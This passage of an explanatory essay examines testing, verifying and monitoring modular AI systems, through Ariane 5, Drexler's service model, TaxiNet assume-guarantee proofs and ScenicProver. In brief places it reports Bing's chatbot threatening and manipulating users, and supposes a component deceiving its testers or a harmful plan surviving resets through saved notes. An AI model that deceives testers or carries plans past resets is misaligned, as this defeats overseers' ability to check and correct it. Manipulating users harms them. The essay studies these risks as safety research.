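# Testing and replacing the parts of modular AI systems as a safety strategy

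## What the strategy proposes and the ideas it rests on

A modular AI system consists of separate parts that work together. In a warehouse robot, one part might turn camera images into a map of shelves and people, another might plan a route across the map, and another might drive the wheels. A part is a module if it has defined inputs and outputs and engineers can test, change or remove it separately. Developers can instead train one large model on the whole task, from raw images to wheel commands, but then there is no obvious place to look when something goes wrong.

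Engineers have long used modular design to keep big projects manageable. As a safety strategy for AI it runs as follows. Developers test each module alone, join the tested modules, watch them while the system runs, and retrain or replace whichever one misbehaves. The attraction is practical. Nobody can try a general-purpose system on everything it might meet, whereas a route planner has a small enough job that its makers can write down what counts as an error. Whether all this makes the whole system more predictable depends on four claims:

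1. Tests of a module on its own find its faults.
2. Results for the parts carry over to the whole.
3. Monitors catch what the tests miss, early enough for something to be done.
4. Engineers can replace a faulty module quickly without causing new faults.

The other claims would be unnecessary if the first two always held. The fourth also makes the second relevant again, because every replacement creates an untried combination of modules.

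### The working vocabulary

The terms below come from software and safety engineering. The examples all concern the imaginary warehouse robot.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Everything one module passes to another, and whatever the designers of each took for granted about the other | The map, plus the unwritten understanding that distances are in metres |
| Unit test | A test of one module alone | Engineers run the camera module on 10,000 labelled photographs |
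| Integration test | A test of several modules joined | The planner works from the camera module's real maps, errors included |
| System test | A test of the whole system in its setting | The robot does a night shift in a working warehouse |
| Contract | A pair of statements about a module: if its inputs and surroundings meet the assumption, its outputs meet the guarantee | If the lights are on, the map shows every person within five metres |
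| Runtime monitor | A check on a module's outputs while the system is operating | A small program rejects any route that passes too close to a person |
| Fallback | The simpler controller, earlier version or safe stop that takes over when a monitor objects | The robot brakes and waits |
| Regression | A case the old version handled correctly and its replacement gets wrong | The retrained camera module is better with forklifts but now misses ladders |
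| Common-cause failure | One cause that makes several parts fail together, including a part and its spare | Dust covers the main camera and the spare |

Of these, the contract matters most for the second claim. Formal rules exist for combining contracts so that one module's guarantee satisfies the next module's assumption. But a guarantee holds only while its assumption does. If the camera module's contract assumes that the lights are on, the module could do anything in the dark without breaching it. Unit tests also cover only the conditions that the testers thought to supply.

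### Complexity and coupling

The idea that separation limits damage owes much to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who in *Accidents, Normal* sorts systems by complexity and coupling. Complexity is the extent to which parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex, because trouble in the first stage can spread to the second. An assembly line is linear, because a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end. Coupling is tighter when there is less slack between one event and the next. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow in a fixed order without delay, there is only one way to reach the goal, and the only buffers and spares are those a designer planned in advance.

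The two dimensions vary independently. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so operators can understand a failure and still be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can replace a teacher or reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow developed his theory from the 1979 accident at one of them, Three Mile Island. Operators could have handled any one of the four failures there, but the failures interacted, the instruments gave misleading readings, and the staff made matters worse by following their training. Over half the core melted. Perrow calls this a system accident, to distinguish it from the far more common kind, in which a component breaks.

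Unforeseen combinations arise more often in a more complex modular AI system, and tight coupling between the modules leaves less time to deal with them. Loose coupling should contain a fault because a delay between two modules gives a monitor time to check what passes between them, and because another module can take over from the faulty one. Designers can also loosen a system that began tightly coupled, as they did in air traffic control with separation rules and narrow routes. The year 2000 date change gave some encouragement, because many computers failed but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, though a huge repair effort had preceded the date change.

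A system divided into modules is still as tightly coupled as a single block if the modules exchange data every few milliseconds, with no spare route and no pause. Division also creates interfaces, which *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an essay on aviation, treats as parts, so there is more to test. Safeguards such as a runtime monitor and a fallback are also modules with interfaces. Perrow warns in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that extra precautions add complexity and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown.

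### Ariane 5: a tested module in a new rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the loss to the inertial reference system, a module that engineers had carried over almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The module measured the rocket's orientation and movement and sent the measurements to the main computer, which used them to steer.

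Its software included a routine for aligning the sensors on the launch pad. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart quickly after a late hold in the countdown, a feature they had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The routine converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number stayed safely below that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and 36.7 seconds into the sequence the number exceeded the limit.

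The rocket carried a spare unit with identical hardware and software, running in parallel. The spare failed first, and the active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, described the failures as simultaneous. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles hard to one side to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke the rocket apart.

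The unit's own tests had been rigorous, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 required, but none used Ariane 5's trajectory because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification. In the system simulations, the engineers replaced the real unit with a software model, partly because the unit had already qualified on its own. They also had technical reasons, concerning precision and timing, which the Inquiry Board accepted. But the Board saw a definite risk in treating such critical equipment as proven by its own tests or by its record on Ariane 4. The engineers could have detected the fault if they had included the real unit in the simulations. Simulations after the accident, using the actual flight path, reproduced the fault.

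The software detected the error, but its specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, when a healthy spare can take over, but is disastrous when the spare contains the same mistake. Among other remedies, the Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates, and that reviewers identify every implicit assumption in the flight code about the values it would receive. The second remedy is much harder to apply to a neural network, because many of its assumptions come from the training data and reviewers can't find them in the code.

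### Drexler's services and just-in-time assembly

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a pool of services, whereas much writing on the subject has imagined a single, very capable agent with goals of its own. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component, and some services develop new ones. The pool as a whole has general ability, and no single system in it needs every skill.

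On this account, such a structure lets developers test components as well as whole systems, reuse components that have proved stable, and monitor what passes between them. For example, a component that predicts human preferences is easier to test on its own than inside an agent that might have a reason to deceive its testers. Drexler also argued that correcting errors centrally can limit each copy's risk of encountering a new one. Suppose that *N* copies of a system are in use, and that a central team collects the experience of all of them, corrects each new error, and tests the new version before release. If the correction is prompt enough, only one copy encounters the error before the rest are corrected, so the chance that any particular copy encounters it is at most 1/*N*, or one in 10,000 if there are 10,000 copies.

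The bound holds only if errors appear in one copy at a time and the correction causes no regressions. Because all the copies run the same software, a change in the world that reaches all of them within the hour causes a common-cause failure that spreads faster than any central team can correct it.

Drexler did not claim that safe components guarantee a safe system. Some configurations of stable components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways, and coupled services might come to act like an agent that nobody meant to build. He considered this an easier problem than confining a self-modifying agent, and left the conditions for avoiding it to further research. He also conceded that a system trained end to end, on the final result alone, may have no separable components to test.

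A more drastic 2025 version of the strategy also limits how long any module stays in service. It is based on just-in-time assembly, in which a factory brings components together only when a job requires them. Makers of nuclear fuel have a safety reason to work this way, since small stocks of enriched uranium reduce the risk of an accidental chain reaction. AI developers would similarly assemble specialised modules for one job and take the system apart afterwards. They would often clear its context (the text it is working from) and occasionally reset its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), then retrain the model and give the unfinished project to the new version. To save money, they might keep a shared core and swap only the small output sections, or "heads", as people already do with small adapters in language models. Each module would have its own safety requirements, which would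 be stricter where a mistake could do serious harm.

The resets are meant to disrupt harmful plans, which usually take several steps, with waits in between for a reply or a result. A system that loses its memory between steps has trouble finishing. Microsoft's Bing chatbot offers a mild precedent. It threatened and manipulated some users in long conversations soon after its launch in 2023, so Microsoft limited users to five turns a session and 50 a day, and shorter sessions did seem to help. But the problem there was confusion that built up over a long conversation, rather than a plan. A plan could survive a reset if enough of it remained in the notes and unfinished work passed to the next version. A model retrained on the same data may also acquire the same fault again, much as Ariane's spare unit had the same flaw as the active one. The proposal's supporters accept that none of this would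 solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems aims that people can endorse, and they would want well-aligned modules as well.

### Does the work divide?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Drexler that many complex tasks do not split into separable subtasks. He gave the example of writing the reply itself, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on much else he knew, and changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding while another did the writing.

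Ngo doubted that modules whose roles and interfaces people specify, or can even understand, would keep up with ones that a system learns for itself, given that end-to-end training was already beating hand-designed structures on fairly simple tasks. He did not deny that advanced AI might have modules, but he argued that the idea loses its point unless each service has a known task, since otherwise one could call each lobe of the human brain a service. He also saw a trade-off in the size of the parts, because powerful services are hard to make safe one by one but weak ones are hard to combine into something competitive. Whatever combines them needs to understand the world broadly and plan far ahead, so it may itself be dangerous.

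About seven years after the original report, Drexler pointed out in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that compound systems with many components had become dominant, and that "agentic" products mostly organise bounded tasks. This is a fair description of how developers now build, but it answers only part of the objection, because the central module in many of these systems is a general language model, which its makers trained as one piece and cannot take apart by function.

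The newer essay also differs in basing trust on how the components are arranged. Rival systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose, and monitors watch the execution. This is meant to ensure that no component is critical and none needs a guarantee of reliability. The approach relies less on unit tests than the 2019 report did and much more on the components being independent, so Drexler calls for critics and monitors with diverse training. If the proposer, the critic and the monitor all derive from the same underlying model, they may well share its blind spots, and approval from all three then provides little more assurance than approval from one.

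### Faults that no part reveals

A compositional failure is unsafe behaviour that appears only when engineers combine parts they had found safe individually. In *Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby attributes such surprises to the builders' ignorance. They may not know everything they will want from the finished system, everything each component can do, or every way the components interact. He adds that some systems have no accurate description simpler than the system itself, so any simplified analysis of them will leave something out.

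The careful way to reduce that ignorance is to test from the bottom up. Engineers test the smallest modules, join two that interact, test the pair as a single module, and continue until they have tested the whole system. The work grows quickly with the number of modules, since twenty modules make 190 pairs and more than a million subsets, although engineers can skip groups whose members never interact.

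Building upwards also relies on problems appearing early, in a small group of modules and in a harmless form. Suppose the software running a warehouse has started hoarding stock it should ship. A test of two or three modules might reveal a sign of this, such as a gate camera that reports delivery drivers as intruders. But it is also possible that every module would pass, alone and in each smaller group, and that the hoarding would appear only in the complete system. This raises the question of whether a system can misbehave in a way that no subset of its parts reveals.

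## An aircraft steered by a camera network: proving the whole from its parts

Developers can look for compositional failures by testing larger and larger groups of modules, or they can try to prove that none can occur by working out what each module must do for the whole system to be safe. Such a proof is difficult when one of the modules is a neural network, because developers train networks on examples and rarely write specifications for them. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, which studies an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. They left the network out of the analysis and calculated the requirement that any network in its place would have to meet.

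### The taxiing system

Boeing developed the network, TaxiNet, for an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet has 24 layers and uses each camera picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line, in metres, and the angle between its heading and the line, in degrees. A controller uses the two estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. A bad estimate can cause a bad turn, which affects every later picture.

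The project's industrial partner set two safety limits. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, or it will leave the taxiway. Its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line, because the aircraft would be hard to manoeuvre from a sharper angle. TaxiNet's outputs always lie within these limits, but the aircraft can still exceed them.

Engineers can write workable models of the controller and of how the aircraft moves, but the camera and the network are much harder to model. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible values, and light and weather can change any of the pixels. Three of the same researchers had earlier tried to prove facts about networks directly. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu described a collision-avoidance network for drones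 that takes only five numbers as input. They found 125 small regions of input in which the network always gives the right answer, and 52 more in which it never gives a particular wrong one. A contract could cover only those regions, and the researchers had no precise way to connect it to the safety of a whole aircraft. The 2023 method instead starts from the aircraft and works back to the network.

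### The assume-guarantee rule

The method uses the assume-guarantee rule, the simplest formal rule for combining contracts. Call the controller and the aircraft *M*₁, and the camera and the network *M*₂. *P* is the safety property, meaning that the aircraft stays within both limits. *A* is an assumption about what *M*₂ sends to the controller. The notation ⟨*A*, *M*, *P*⟩ means that any system which contains *M* and satisfies *A* also satisfies *P*. The rule is then:

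> If ⟨*A*, *M*₁, *P*⟩ and ⟨true, *M*₂, *A*⟩, then ⟨true, *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂, *P*⟩.

"True" means that nothing is assumed, and ∥ means that the two parts run together. In words, if the controller and aircraft are safe whenever perception satisfies *A*, and perception does satisfy *A*, then the whole system is safe. This proves the system safe without anyone having to analyse all the parts at once.

The hard part is finding a suitable *A*. If it is too strict, no real network will satisfy it. If it is too lax, the aircraft can leave the taxiway even when *A* holds. Engineers usually write such assumptions by hand, which is slow, and they may leave out something important, as Ariane 5's engineers did with the rocket's trajectory.

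### Computing the weakest assumption

Păsăreanu's team automatically calculated the weakest assumption *A*, which is the least demanding one that still keeps the system safe. A perception module satisfies this assumption if and only if the whole system is safe with that module in it. The calculation has six steps.

1. The researchers model the controller and aircraft as a machine with a finite number of states. To do this, they divide the distances and angles into intervals. Their coarsest version has three positions and three headings.
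2. They run the model with perfect estimates. It never breaches a limit, so any remaining danger must come from wrong estimates.
3. They let the estimates take any value at any time, however far from the truth, and send every breach of a limit to a single error state.
4. An algorithm works backwards from the error state. If the aircraft could reach the error state before the network supplies another estimate, the algorithm treats the aircraft's current state as an error too.
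5. The algorithm merges states that nobody could tell apart from the messages at the interface. If the same messages could lead either to safety or to an error, it counts them as an error.
6. It deletes the error state and every step into it. What remains is a smaller machine, whose paths are the safe sequences of messages.

The algorithm does not restrict messages that the controller and aircraft never exchange, since these can do no harm. It never uses the network, its training data or any pictures.

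The team computed two versions of the assumption. One refers to both the true and estimated positions, so it is useful for testing, when the aircraft's true position is known for each picture. The other refers only to the estimates, so a monitor can use it in operation, when the true position is unknown. The estimates-only version is generally stricter because safe and unsafe sequences are harder to tell apart without the true positions, and for some systems it would permit no sequences at all.

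### A wrong estimate can be safe

In the coarsest version, the aircraft is in the left, centre or right third of the taxiway, and it points left, roughly straight or right. Pointing right means pointing between about 12 and 35 degrees to the right of the line. The controller responds to the estimates as follows.

| Estimated position | Pointing left | Straight | Pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
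| Left third | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right third | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

Suppose that the aircraft is really in the right third and pointing right. If it goes straight, it will leave the taxiway, and if it turns right, it will exceed 35 degrees. Only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine possible estimates produce a left turn, so the specification for this situation is:

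> If the aircraft is in the right third and pointing right, the estimate must be "centre, pointing right", "right third, straight" or "right third, pointing right".

Two of the three acceptable estimates are wrong, but they do no harm because the controller gives the same command as it would for the correct estimate. The requirement is looser still when the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight. No single estimate can then take it past a limit, although two bad estimates in a row can.

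This tolerance makes a large difference. The researchers published the error rates of one version of TaxiNet, sorted by the aircraft's true position and heading. When the aircraft is in the right third and pointing right, those rates imply that both estimates are correct only about 31% of the time, but the resulting command is safe about 74% of the time. This calculation treats errors in distance and angle as independent, as the researchers' model does.

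Testers can check such specifications one picture at a time. A network that meets all of them also satisfies the full weakest assumption, but a network can satisfy that assumption without meeting all of them, because the specifications are somewhat stricter. An ordinary accuracy test gives the same weight to an error that doesn't affect the steering as to one that sends the aircraft off the taxiway, whereas a test based on the specifications counts only errors that matter to the whole system. The industrial partner used the specifications to help write requirements for the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues also proposed training networks to meet them, but did not try it.

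### What a replacement network inherits

Because the calculation does not refer to TaxiNet, its result also applies to a retrained TaxiNet or a completely different network. Engineers need only show that the new network satisfies the same assumption, and the rule then combines this with the existing proof about the controller and aircraft to show that the whole system is safe. This is the strongest support for the claim that developers can replace a faulty module without causing new faults, since a regression matters only if it breaks the assumption. If engineers change the controller or the aircraft, however, they must calculate a new assumption and check the existing network against it.

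The assumptions were small enough to be practical. With three positions, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states, while the estimates-only assumption had 7. With 101 positions, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. Each extra position added three states to the assumption, whereas the model grew roughly with the square of the number of positions. The largest calculation took about 82 seconds on a laptop. The method could still fail on more complicated systems, because the number of states tends to multiply whenever engineers add a component. The researchers suggested grouping outputs that lead to the same decision.

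### A monitor derived from the proof

Since nobody could prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, the team turned the estimates-only version into a runtime monitor. The monitor follows the sequence of estimates through the small machine and stops the system if an estimate has no permitted path. This enforces the second half of the rule, because the controller never acts on a forbidden estimate.

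The monitor tracks the aircraft without observing it directly. Beginning with the known starting point, it calculates from each estimate which command the controller will give and where that command should take the aircraft. Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight, and TaxiNet wrongly reports that it is pointing left. The controller turns right, which in the model puts the aircraft in the right third, pointing right. The monitor then stops the system unless the next estimate calls for a left turn.

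To find out how often this would happen, the researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from their partner and counted how often each true state led to each estimate. They added these frequencies to their model and analysed it with PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in such models. They confirmed that the monitored aircraft never breached either limit, and found that the probability of a stop tends to 1 as the run gets longer. That probability rose much more slowly for the more accurate of the two versions of the network they tested.

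The published error rates help explain the stops. When the aircraft was in the centre and heading straight, TaxiNet estimated that it was heading left about 30% of the time. The controller would then usually turn right, into the situation in which only 74% of estimates are safe. On those figures, the monitor would stop about 8% of runs within the first two estimates. Even with a far better network, the monitor would eventually stop the run, because small risks accumulate. If the chance of a stop were 1% in each minute, the total chance would reach 63% after 100 minutes and more than 99% after 500.

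In the model, each stop prevents a real failure, because the weakest assumption rules out only estimates that would lead to one. The monitor therefore turns failures into stops without making TaxiNet itself more reliable. Developers can use the frequency of those stops to judge how much better the network needs to be.

### What the proof leaves open

The most important gap is that nobody has proved that the network always satisfies its side of the contract. Păsăreanu and colleagues considered a formal check infeasible because the network was too complex and they could not model the camera and its surroundings precisely. Testing the network on more images can show at most that it usually satisfies the contract. The absolute guarantee therefore applies only to the system with its monitor.

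That guarantee in turn depends on the models of the controller and aircraft. In the coarsest model, a command given from a particular position and heading always moves the aircraft to the same new position and heading. A real aircraft may drift in a crosswind or respond slowly to the steering. The monitor would then have the wrong position for the aircraft and could approve an estimate that leads off the taxiway. A second sensor that measured the true position would help, where one is available. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses a later model of the same task, which includes a small chance that wind or a steering fault sends the aircraft in a different direction from the command.

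Stopping must also be safe. In the 2023 model, the run ends when the monitor flags a problem, and the model does not represent braking or what is behind the aircraft. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but it should not stop in the path of another. Scarbro and colleagues also did not study which fallback to use, though they listed options such as taking another reading or alerting a human operator. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback would need its own safety argument.

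The case has only one learned module. A system with a camera and a laser scanner, each with its own network, would need a way to divide the assumption between the two networks. The team left that problem for future work.

### Do the models hold in the real environment?

Much of the work since 2023 concerns differences between the modelled camera and the real one, including those caused by lighting. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, sorted Boeing's images into bright and dark. TaxiNet put the heading in the right interval for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The researchers then calculated the worst-case chance that an aircraft without a monitor would breach a limit during two consecutive 20-step stretches, assuming at least a 90% chance that it began in the central interval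 and heading straight.

| Lighting in the two stretches | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light, and much too low for one that taxis in the dark. Light changes how often the network satisfies the weakest assumption. The assumption itself stays the same, because light does not affect how the controller responds to an estimate.

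A change elsewhere in the system can also make the network's test results out of date. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) distinguished two reasons. A new controller may steer the aircraft more often to positions that are difficult for TaxiNet, even though the network's error rate at each position is unchanged. New conditions, such as poor light, can change the error rates themselves. Recording errors separately for each position accounts for a new controller. To allow for new conditions, the researchers replaced each error rate with a range of plausible values and built monitors that block an action unless it is likely enough to be safe across the whole range.

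The results show that keeping the aircraft safe is much harder when a monitor has to infer its position from unreliable estimates. In simulated TaxiNet runs of 20 steps, at the setting with the fewest failures, the most rigorous monitor let the aircraft fail in 25.5% of runs and reached a point where it blocked every action in another 21.5%. A simpler monitor reduced failures to 8.5% but blocked every action at some point in the other 91.5% of runs. An older method, which considers whether an error is possible but not how likely it is, blocked almost every run from the first step. The formal guarantees are also weak. At the strictest threshold tested, 95% confidence at each step, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

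Other researchers try to account for the camera in the proof by replacing it with a learned model that generates pictures. A taxiing benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) joins such a generator to the controller network. A verification program then has only four input numbers to handle, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variation between pictures. The proof covers every picture the generator can produce, but a real camera may produce others.

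Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, built smaller generators in which the variation comes from physical quantities such as lighting. For taxiing, these reproduced unseen pictures more accurately than earlier generators. They also improved the proof procedure and tried it on a car's emergency braking, using an existing generator of small greyscale pictures. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, proved 6,536 safe and found failures in the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% undecided. Their guarantees apply to the system with a generator in place of the camera, and no formal result connects any of these generators to a real camera. They trained and tested their own generators only on simulated pictures.

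They also found that a more accurate network can be harder to verify. With a small perception network, the procedure proved 120 cells safe in about 10 hours on one graphics processor. With a much larger network of a different design, whose distance errors were less than half as big, it proved 10 cells safe. Developers who want a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate module, which will make a monitor stop the system more often.

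Another approach is to measure whether an existing model still fits when the environment changes. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) first build a model in which each perception error rate has a range, and use it to calculate a minimum chance of safe operation. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that the error rates there fall within the model's ranges. If that probability is low, engineers should not rely on the earlier safety calculation. Engineers can therefore check a contract's assumption before deployment. Such a check is necessary because a contract for a learned module documents what engineers expect of it but does not guarantee that the module will comply (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation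 Models*).

Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that had to reach a target. When the environment had not changed, the method put the probability that the model still fitted between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten altered environments, where the agent's success rate fell to between 50% and 2.5%, it put that probability at zero every time. The alterations were large, however, and the researchers excluded smaller ones because they could not classify them conclusively. They have not tried the method on TaxiNet. The score is a median over all the states in the model, so nearly half of the states could fit badly without lowering it much. For a taxiing aircraft, the badly fitting states might be those near the edge of the taxiway, where only one command is safe.

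## An emergency braking system: adding up the test results of separate parts

Tests of a complex network like TaxiNet can show only that it satisfies its contract most of the time, but the assume-guarantee rule requires it to do so always. If each module satisfies its contract in, for example, 99% of runs, developers need a way to calculate how reliable the whole system is. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) described a software tool that does this and tried it on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking.

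### One car, three kinds of evidence

In the example, a carmaker must convince a regulator that its car will keep a minimum distance from the car ahead in a stated share of cases. The car measures that distance with a radar, a laser and a camera. A median filter passes the middle reading to the controller, which sets the throttle or the brakes, and an actuator carries out the command. The evidence for the contracts consists of proofs, simulated tests and outside assurances, such as a sensor manufacturer's specification.

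| Module | Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | If the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, the reading is within 0.1 metres of the truth | Manufacturer's assurance |
| Laser | If there is no rain or snow, the reading is within 0.1 metres of the truth | Manufacturer's assurance |
| Camera | None | None |
| Median filter | The output is the middle of the three readings | Proof |
| All perception modules together, in other conditions | The output is within 0.1 metres of the truth | Simulated tests |
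| Controller | If the measured distance is below a danger threshold, the command is to brake fully | Proof |
| Actuator | Full braking slows the car by a set amount at each step | Assumed to hold in at least 99% of runs |

If two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the truth, the middle one must be too, however bad the third is. The perception system is therefore accurate whenever the radar and the laser are both within their rated conditions. Those conditions made up 35% of the simulated situations and needed no testing, so the team could spend all its testing time on the other 65%.

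A further proof connects the contracts to the safety requirement. It shows that if the distance estimate is accurate, the controller brakes in time and the brakes work, then the car stays more than 5 metres from the one ahead. This proof applies only when neither car exceeds about 19 km/h and the car ahead brakes no harder than the one behind. A program called Lean checked each proof.

### Why the failures add up

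Let *p*₁ be the chance that the first module satisfies its contract, and *p*₂ the chance that the second does. They fail with chances 1 − *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₂. The chance that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of these two, and equals it only if the modules never fail in the same run. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives the safe rule:

> P(both contracts hold) ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*₁) − (1 − *p*₂) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

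Multiplying the two probabilities instead, as many engineers would, is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one module's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails. The difference is tiny for two reliable parts but large for a long chain.

| Number of parts, each 99% reliable | Guaranteed minimum | If failures are independent | If all parts fail in the same runs |
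|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 98.01% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% | 99% |

With a hundred parts, each could fail in a different 1% of the runs, and then every run would contain a failure. To guarantee that the whole system is 90% reliable, engineers would have to show that each part is 99.9% reliable. That takes about 6,900 failure-free tests per part at 99.9% confidence, or 690,000 in all. Testing the assembled system would take 66 failure-free runs to show 90% reliability at the same confidence. Tests of single parts are usually cheaper, but this method needs so many more of them that it makes sense mainly when proofs can replace many of the tests, or when developers can reuse old results after a change.

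The confidence level is a separate number that describes the testing procedure. At 99.9% confidence, a procedure gives a valid bound at least 999 times in 1,000. ScenicProver multiplies the confidence levels of separate pieces of evidence, so two at 99.9% give 99.8%. This step assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, but not that the modules fail independently.

### Spare parts reverse the error

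In a chain where every part must work, shared failures leave more runs with no failure at all, so multiplying the parts' success rates underestimates the chain's reliability. With a part and its spare, shared failures make the system less reliable than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Suppose that two braking computers each fail 1% of the time and the car is safe if either works. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time, or once in 10,000 runs. But they could fail together 1% of the time, and then the spare would add no protection, as on Ariane 5.

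The braking example avoids this problem partly because the simulated radar reads too high when it fails and the simulated laser reads too low, which leaves the camera's reading as the median. If one cause pushed two sensors in the same direction, the median would be wrong too.

Language models provide good evidence of how far from independent real failures can be. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave 6,000 retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy, to two agents running on the same small open model. The first agent passed its output to the second, and ordinary code graded both agents' work. The first failed 39.4% of the tasks and the second 37.2%.

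| Outcome | Worst case | If failures are independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 23.4% | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| Both agents fail | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |

As a chain, the pair did far better than multiplying the two agents' success rates would predict, but with one agent as the other's backup, it did almost as badly as it could. Some errors may have passed from the first agent to the second, but failures were also strongly linked between agents that worked in parallel and never saw each other's output.

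Using a different model for the second agent helped only a little. When that model came from another company, both agents failed on 33.1% of the tasks, compared with the 14.0% expected if their failures were independent, probably partly because some tasks are hard for every model. Failures were also correlated when a much stronger model, Grok 4.5, did the first step and the small model did the second. Both failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, compared with about two expected under independence, though here too the first agent's errors could have affected the second.

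### What eight hours of simulation showed

Vin and colleagues compared two ways of spending eight hours on the braking system. When they tested perception in all conditions, they could show that it was accurate in at least 92.55% of runs. When they used the proof for 35% of conditions and tested only the rest, the figure rose to 95.59%. Combining each with the actuator's assumed 99% gives the final bounds:

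> 92.55% + 99% − 100% = 91.55%
>
> 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%

Both bounds have 99.8% confidence. The controller adds nothing to this sum because its contract has a proof. The researchers also reported that the second method needed 15 minutes to beat the result the first method reached in eight hours.

They said the 91.55% came from testing the system as a single block, but the published evidence shows that they tested only perception that way. In both calculations, they assumed the actuator's 99%. A true test of the whole system would count how often the car came within 5 metres of the one ahead. That could produce a figure much higher than 91.55%, because a distance error of slightly more than 0.1 metres might not lead to a near miss.

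The published counts also raise a doubt about the improvement. Outside the rated conditions, perception failed in 197 of 3,643 valid runs, or 5.4%. If it never failed within the rated conditions, it should have failed in about 3.5% of runs when tested in all conditions. It failed in 220 of 3,594, or 6.1%, and the difference is too large to be chance. Perhaps the simulated sensors sometimes fell short of their guaranteed accuracy even in rated conditions, or the two experiments differed in some other way. If the sensors did fall short, the manufacturers' assurances are false in the simulator and the 94.59% is not a valid bound there. The doubt affects most of the gain, since about 2.5 of the 3 points come from the higher pass rate and the rest from having more runs to count.

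The team's second example, a drone flying along a wall in the wind, is a cleaner comparison because the baseline tested the whole drone. The drone had to stay more than a metre from the wall and the floor and, when far from either one, to keep approaching it. It estimated its position by satellite and camera. Proofs and assumed guarantees covered the 53% of simulated situations with good satellite reception and limited wind. After eight hours, the combined method gave a bound of 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for whole-drone testing, both at 99.9% confidence.

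The drone never failed in either set of runs, so the two bounds depend only on the number of successes counted under each method. With *n* successes and no failures, the bound is 0.001 to the power of 1/*n*. Whole-drone testing had 1,752 successes. The combined method had 1,738 from simulation and 1,980 from situations where the proof made simulation unnecessary. Its larger total roughly halved the highest failure rate that the tests could not rule out, but did not show that the drone was any safer.

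Writing proofs used to be a large part of the work in this method. The researchers spent a long time writing the braking proofs by hand, but the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates each statement from the contracts and Lean checks the proof, so Lean would reject a faulty proof from the AI before it could lead to a false guarantee.

### What a replacement makes out of date

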